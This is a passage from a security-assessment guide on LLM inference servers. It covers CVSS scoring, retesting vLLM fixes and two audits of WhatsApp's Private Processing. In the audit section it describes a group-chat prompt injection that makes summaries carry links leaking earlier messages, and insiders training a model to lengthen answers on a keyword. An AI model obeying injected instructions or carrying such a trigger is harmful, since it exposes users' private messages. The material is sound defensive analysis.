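| A malformed output schema crashes the engine | 7.5 | Only holders of the coding tool's key can send a schema | 6.5 |
| Under load, customers sometimes receive part of another customer's answer | 5.3 | The answers contain account details | 8.3 |

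The scores use CVSS 3.1, which lets an assessor adjust the generic assumptions to suit a deployment. For flaws like these, the score is the sum of one number for impact and another for ease of attack, rounded up to one decimal place.

The mixed-up answers score 1.41 for generic impact, because the attacker can't choose what leaks, and 3.89 for ease of attack, for a total of 5.3. At the bank, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality as high and marks confidentiality as especially important, which raises the impact to 5.39. An attacker would need a customer account, so ease of attack falls to 2.84. The new total is 8.23, which rounds up to 8.3.

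The bank should fix the mixed-up answers first, and probably take the chatbot off the shared engine until it has. The CVSS score of 8.3 understates the problem, because CVSS describes what an attacker could do, and this leak would also happen by accident. The bank should fix the crash next. A developer could stop the customers' chatbot as well as the coding tool, so the gateway should reject output schemas until a repair is ready.

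Fixing the pickle flaw can wait until the next planned upgrade, but its score of 0.0 depends on a feature staying off. The report should name the setting that controls this feature and the person responsible for it.

### Reporting what the tests covered

For each finding, the report needs the exact build, the input, the result, how often the assessor reproduced it, both scores, a proposed fix and an owner. The bank should keep a restricted annex for inputs that could serve as attacks.

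The report also has to cover the parts where the assessor found nothing. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "no isolation problems found" is based on three minutes of testing or three weeks. In a useful entry for the bank, the assessor might write that they ran 3,000 randomly generated traces of 50 requests each, with text, images and one adapter, at production cache size, and found no leaks. They would add that they didn't test audio, a second adapter or the overflow provider, and give the reason for each.

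The number of tests without a failure puts a limit on how common a fault could be. With *n* independent tests and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly

3 / *n*

For 3,000 traces, this is 1 in 1,000. If the bank handles 100,000 requests a day, the equivalent of 2,000 traces, a fault at that rate would still occur about twice a day. The calculation also assumes that the test traces resemble real traffic, and it does not account for an attacker who works out which unusual combination triggers the fault.

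### Repairing, retesting and deciding when to test again

Repeating the original test is not enough to confirm a repair, as vLLM's history of unsafe link fetching shows. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) records an October 2025 flaw that let callers direct the server to internal addresses. OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) records another in the same component, from January 2026. The code used two libraries to parse URLs, and a caller could exploit a difference between them to bypass the address restriction.

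The fix for that flaw had a similar weakness, because the library that checked an address and the one that fetched it could still interpret it differently. NVD's *CVE-2026-25960 Detail* describes this bypass, and Wiz lists 0.17.0 as the fixed version. GitLab later listed another case, in which the code for one model family fetched images and audio without the shared protection.

The bank's retest should therefore include the original input, variations on it, and every other route or model component that does the same job. Timing may matter as well. vLLM's later protection against malformed prompt embeddings worked when a request contained one embedding, but when it contained two, finishing the first could switch off the check before the second had loaded. Repeating the original single-embedding test would have missed this flaw.

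Some changes call for new tests even if nobody has reported a problem:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| Engine upgrade | All route and limit checks, saved fuzzing inputs, and isolation under load |
| New adapter | Its source and permissions, then mixed requests for the base model and every adapter |
| New model | File fingerprints, custom code, the chat template and identity |
| New media type | The decoder, size limits, link fetching and stored results |
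| Newly disclosed flaw | Whether its conditions hold at the bank, then a search for the same mistake elsewhere |
| Change to the gateway or network | Access with all three kinds of key, and what each server can reach |

Engine upgrades can change which routes require a key. One older version of vLLM's documentation lists only paths that begin with `/v1` as protected. Later documentation adds `/v2` and `/inference`, and another version also includes `/cohere`. A proxy rule based on the old list could leave a new route open.

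A flaw in another project's software can also be a reason to test. Dong and colleagues examined 251 published vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure and found the same mistakes in different projects. Unsafe link fetching appeared 11 times across seven projects, and unsafe deserialization during model loading appeared nine times across five. If researchers announce a link-fetching flaw in SGLang, the bank should check how its vLLM servers handle links, even if no vLLM advisory exists.

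The bank can automate the quickest checks. Kroll suggests regular tests that try to reach an inference server from outside and raise an alarm if they succeed. The bank could run these along with the route checks after every deployment, and keep the longer fuzzing runs for engine upgrades, new models and new media types.

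## What published audits of confidential AI serving systems found

A bank that rents GPU machines can ask for trusted execution environments to hide its prompts from the machines' operator. Few customers can test that protection themselves, so most have to rely on audits that others commissioned. In 2025, two security firms audited WhatsApp's Private Processing, which gives a rare chance to compare different auditors' findings.

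WhatsApp's Private Processing uses a language model to summarise a user's unread messages. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, and Meta wanted to preserve that privacy while running the model on its own servers. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes Trail of Bits' audit of the system, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's.

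The user's phone sends the messages to an orchestrator. The orchestrator passes them to a machine that writes the summary, then has another machine check the summary against Meta's standards. All three run as confidential virtual machines, which means an AMD processor encrypts their memory so that the host computer can't read it. The two machines that run models also use NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode.

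### How attestation works

Before the phone sends any messages, it checks what it is talking to:

1. **Measure.** As the virtual machine starts, a small security processor inside the AMD chip computes a hash of the software being loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
2. **Sign.** The virtual machine creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The security processor signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the public key, using a signing key unique to the chip.
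3. **Check.** The phone uses a certificate from AMD to confirm that a real AMD chip signed the report. It then compares the measurement with a reference value signed by an outside company, Cloudflare, which keeps a public log of these values.
4. **Connect.** The phone sets up an encrypted connection using the public key in the report. Only software with the matching private key can complete the connection. If a check fails, the phone disconnects without sending any messages.

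The orchestrator repeats these steps before it contacts the other two machines.

The NEAR AI incident showed that a valid attestation doesn't rule out flaws in the measured software. Attestation also doesn't cover anything left out of the measurement, and it helps only if the phone makes every necessary check. Both audits found gaps of these kinds.

### Data loaded after the measurement

The virtual machine read some of its settings from a disk image that the host supplied after the measurement. One file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start. Hess and colleagues found that the machine accepted any variable, including one that makes Linux load extra code into a program. A Meta engineer who could change the file could have copied users' messages while the attestation remained valid. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, and their values can't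 contain special characters or exceed 50 characters.

Bakos Lang and colleagues examined the same file and reported a different problem. The file also contained network addresses and port numbers, which someone could change without affecting the attestation. They rated the problem low risk and did not report that someone could use the file to run code.

The tables that a host gives each virtual machine to describe its hardware created a similar vulnerability. The measurement didn't cover these tables, which can include small programs that read and write memory. Hess and colleagues described a fake device in one and used it to write a number of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. Meta has since changed the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, to compare the tables with an expected hash, which the measurement now includes.

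The host could also attach network cards, which the virtual machine switched on automatically. These cards had no internet address, but Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that they could still carry private data out. One card on the machine they examined had sent 67,536 packets. This shows that the card worked, but not that any user's messages left through it. Meta added rules to block such cards.

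Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* recommends including all loaded data in the measurement or treating it as potentially hostile. An assessor can apply this by listing every file, setting and device the host supplies, then checking which of them would change the measurement.

### Old firmware, stolen keys and replayed reports

Both teams found that the phone didn't compare the firmware version in the attestation report with the version in AMD's certificate for the signing key. AMD repairs flaws in its security processor by updating the firmware, so the phone has to reject chips with old versions. The phone read the version from the report, but the firmware writes that report. If version 3 had a known flaw and the phone required version 8, compromised firmware could put an 8 in the report, but the certificate would still show 3. Meta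 added the comparison.

The phone also accepted reports signed by any AMD chip, wherever it was. Researchers have extracted signing keys from some older chips, and Hess and colleagues note that some of these keys are freely available online. AMD's certificates last seven years, and AMD can't revoke the certificate of a single chip. Someone with a stolen key could therefore sign a false report without touching Meta's hardware.

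The teams disagreed about how serious this was. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the risk low, pointing out that the phone wraps its traffic in a second layer of encryption that only Meta's gateway can remove, so an attacker would need to compromise the gateway too. Hess and colleagues rated the severity high, probably because their audit assumed attackers who work at Meta and may already control parts of its network.

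Meta now publishes a hash of each authorised chip's certificate in a public log. This would help outsiders notice a chip whose key is known to be stolen, but they can't tell from the log whether someone has tampered with a listed chip.

Even a genuine report could be misused, because nothing in it was specific to one connection. An attacker who stole a virtual machine's private key once could keep presenting the matching report from an ordinary computer. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the machine created a new key every five minutes, but each key's certificate was valid for a year. Meta cut the validity period to ten minutes. It also made the phone send a random number with each connection and included that number in the signed report, so an old report no longer matches a new connection.

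### Checks that failed without stopping anything

Some necessary checks existed but had no effect when they failed. If the server left out Cloudflare's signed reference value, the phone skipped the comparison and connected anyway. The code already contained a comment that this exception needed to be removed. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported the problem, and the phone now refuses to connect when the value is missing.

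Hess and colleagues found a similar mistake on the server. They altered a private file so that it no longer matched its published hash. The check printed an error, but the main service started normally. After Meta fixed the mistake, the service no longer started in the same test.

Meta's virtual machines switched on NVIDIA's confidential mode but never verified the GPU's attestation, so a device pretending to be a GPU could have recorded users' messages. Meta's design documents described this verification, and someone who read only those documents would have assumed it was in place. Meta added it after the audit.

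Trail of Bits argues that negative testing, where a tester deliberately gives a system wrong input or leaves input out, would have revealed many of the flaws. To test attestation this way, an assessor can change one item at a time, such as the measurement, the firmware version or the expiry date, and confirm that the connection fails each time.

### Keeping users anonymous

Meta also wanted to prevent its own staff from singling out one user, for example by sending that person's requests to a compromised machine. A relay run by another company, Fastly, hides users' IP addresses from Meta. Meta still has to limit how many requests each person makes, so its server issues anonymous tokens.

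The server signs each token without seeing it. Here is a simplified version with ordinary numbers, in which the server's secret is 7:

- The phone chooses the token 5, adds a random mask of 3 and sends 8.
- The server multiplies 8 by 7 and returns 56.
- The phone removes the mask by subtracting 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves 35.
- Later, the phone anonymously presents the token 5 with proof that it knows 35. The server confirms that 5 × 7 = 35.

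The server received only 8 the first time, so it can't link the token to the user. The real protocol uses points on an elliptic curve, which let the phone remove the mask without learning the server's secret.

Hess and colleagues found that the phone didn't check the server's multiplication. A dishonest server could return 57 to one targeted user, whose phone would end up with 36. When that phone later made an anonymous request, the failed check would identify the user. Meta now sends a mathematical proof that the server used the right secret. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe the tokens as preventing this kind of tracking and list no finding about them. However, the final version of their report came after the repair.

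Both audit teams found that Meta could give each user a different encryption key for the gateway and then recognise people by their keys. Phones now get the keys from Fastly instead of Meta.

Timing could still help identify someone. The delay between a phone fetching a token and first using it is usually fairly predictable, so a Meta engineer with access to the right logs could try to match the two events. Meta considered this difficult once many people were using the service and left the issue unresolved, though it planned to make the delay less predictable.

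NCC Group found a related problem in its 2025 review of Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service. The relay that hides users' addresses leaked information through timing. If a relay forwards each request almost immediately, someone who can watch traffic on both sides may be able to match incoming and outgoing requests. This is much easier when few people are using the relay.

Hess and colleagues describe how insiders could also use the size of WhatsApp's encrypted answers to detect a chosen keyword. The insiders would train a model to write unusually long answers whenever the keyword appears, then look for those answers on the network. Both teams recommended padding messages with a method called Padmé, which Bakos Lang and colleagues say adds about 12% to message sizes on average. Meta judged the leak too small to justify the work of adding padding.

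### Model files and a replaced engine

When Trail of Bits began its audit, Meta's Private Processing loaded model weights from pickle files, which can run code when loaded. Meta makes its private model files available only to reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and Hess and colleagues warned that even these reviewers might miss well-hidden code.

The published hashes of these private files also had a weakness. Meta hashed the contents of each file in a folder, in alphabetical order of file name, but left out the names. Suppose one folder contains `long.txt` with prompt A and `short.txt` with prompt B, and another contains `ignored.txt` with prompt A and `long.txt` with prompt B. Both folders have the same hash, but the model would use prompt A for long conversations with the first and prompt B with the second. An insider could have hidden harmful content in a file that reviewers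 thought was unused, then renamed the files so that the service loaded it.

Meta solved the pickle problem by replacing its PyTorch-based inference code with vLLM and storing the weights in safetensors format. It left the folder hashes unchanged, arguing that private files could no longer run code.

Both teams began by reviewing an engine that Meta then replaced with vLLM, which matters a lot for judging whether the serving layer is secure. Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded software dependencies from their scope, and Hess and colleagues spent five engineer-days checking the fixes without reviewing the whole system again. None of the 49 findings in the two reports concerns a shared prefix cache or one user's request corrupting another's answer.

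Bakos Lang and colleagues argue that a hostile request can't affect later ones because the model servers save nothing from users' requests. With vLLM, the servers save nothing only if prefix caching is off.

Meta reduced the risk by running the engine in a container with limited communication. The service also sent only text at the time of the audit, so an attacker would have had trouble reaching flaws in vLLM's image and video decoders.

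### Matching the two lists

| | Hess and colleagues, Trail of Bits | Bakos Lang and colleagues, NCC Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks in February 2025 | 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 |
| Main methods | Reading code and settings, tests with modified hosts, fuzzing | Mostly reading source code |
| Judged against | Meta's design goals and a list of threats | Seven assurances set by Meta |
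| Left out | Physical attacks, prompt injection, third-party software | Third parties' services, software dependencies |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21: 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
| After repairs | 16 fixed, 4 partly fixed, 8 not fixed | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |

Meta's seven assurances covered user control, privacy, no data retention, protection from targeting, limits on how Meta uses data, enforceable guarantees, and outside verification. Bakos Lang and colleagues confirmed from the source code that only the user can start a summary. They concluded that full outside verification would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation.

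Both teams reported these seven flaws:

| Flaw | Trail of Bits' severity | NCC Group's risk | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta could give users different gateway keys | Medium | Medium | Fixed |
| Phone trusted the firmware's own version number | High | Low | Fixed |
| Phone accepted any AMD chip | High | Low | Partly fixed |
| Measurement left out a settings file | High | Low | Fixed |
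| Phone didn't check which log or type of machine a reference value was for | High | Low | Fixed |
| Approval of old software never expired | Informational | Medium | Fixed |
| Answer sizes were visible | Low | Informational | Not fixed |

An eighth finding overlaps only in part, because both teams found that a stolen key remained useful for too long but identified different causes. If we count it as shared, the reports contain 41 distinct findings, of which 20 came only from Trail of Bits and 13 only from NCC Group. Another reader might match a few findings differently.

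Some of the disagreement about ratings comes from the scales. Hess and colleagues rate severity and difficulty separately, whereas Bakos Lang and colleagues combine them into one risk score. For the firmware version, both teams thought an attack would be very harmful but hard to carry out, so Hess and colleagues rated the severity "high" while Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the risk "low". The teams disagreed more deeply about the settings file, because Bakos Lang and colleagues rated even its potential impact as low.

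### Why the lists differ

The number of findings is a poor measure of which team did better work. NCC Group combined dozens of missing kernel protections into a single finding, while Trail of Bits reported one group of missing processor protections as a separate finding. NCC Group also reported fewer findings despite spending nearly twice as much time.

The audits' findings differ partly because their scopes differed. Trail of Bits excluded prompt injection, while NCC Group had AI specialists on its team. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group found that someone who joined a group chat late could post instructions that made the summary include a link containing earlier messages. Another member who clicked the link would send those messages to the attacker. Meta stopped making links in summaries clickable.

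Access and methods probably affected the findings too. Hess and colleagues ran the virtual machines on hosts they had modified, which is a good way to find out what a malicious host can do with hardware tables. They also warned that a host might infer users' words by watching which parts of memory the tokenizer reads, but they didn't test this.

NCC Group found that the filter deciding which log lines could leave the virtual machine searched for an approved tag anywhere in a line. A line marked `NOT_ALLOWED_TAG` could therefore pass because it contains `ALLOWED_TAG`. The tags in use at the time did not have this problem, and Meta now enforces their format.

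The teams also saw different versions of the code. NCC Group's scope included the type of bootloader that Meta adopted to fix the hardware-table flaw, so its team may have examined the fix instead of the original problem.

A rough calculation suggests how much both teams may have missed. If two teams search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find, the total number of flaws is about

(first team's findings × second team's findings) / findings in common

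The estimate here is 28 × 21 / 8, or about 74 flaws, compared with the 41 the teams found. Neither assumption really holds. The teams partly looked in different places, which makes the estimate too high, and both were likely to find the obvious flaws, which makes it too low. The small overlap is still a good reason to expect a third team would have found more.

### What the reports say about the service today

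Meta hired both firms and agreed the scope with them. The reports still include flaws that Meta chose not to fix, along with its reasons, which makes them much more useful than a certificate. Trail of Bits warns that someone may have altered copies published elsewhere. Readers can compare their copy with the firm's own listing, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), which gives the title and severity of all 28 findings.

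The latest check in either report was on 12 August 2025, nearly 16 months ago, and the service changed quickly even during the audits. On 10 April, Bakos Lang and colleagues found that approvals for all software expired after 90 days. When Hess and colleagues checked the same fix later that month, approvals for virtual machine software expired after three weeks. Both findings can be correct, but they don't show what the limit is now.

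An outsider can check that a phone is connecting to software listed in the public log, but working out what that software does is much harder. Meta planned to publish the finished virtual machine images, but outsiders couldn't rebuild them exactly from source code, so they couldn't confirm that an image contained only the code Meta had shown them.

At the time of the audit, someone at Meta compiled the bootloader by hand. Hess and colleagues explain that a dishonest engineer could have substituted a version that compared only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32, and that it would have passed ordinary tests. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer trying a million altered files per second would find a match in about 72 minutes on average. Meta has since automated its builds and tightened its internal controls, but Hess and colleagues considered the problem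 only partly fixed.

Users also have to trust that Meta doesn't secretly cooperate with Fastly or Cloudflare. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that these companies' contracts are with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent is damage to their reputations. Neither audit tested physical attacks on the chips, and Trail of Bits has since pointed to newly published attacks on AMD's and Intel's protected hardware.

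If the bank sent its overflow traffic to a provider with attested machines, it could ask for the measurement of the build that the auditors tested and compare it with the measurement its own software receives today. A match would mean the measured software is the same, although model files and settings outside the measurement might have changed. If the measurements differ, the bank should ask what changed and whether anyone outside the provider has reviewed the changes.
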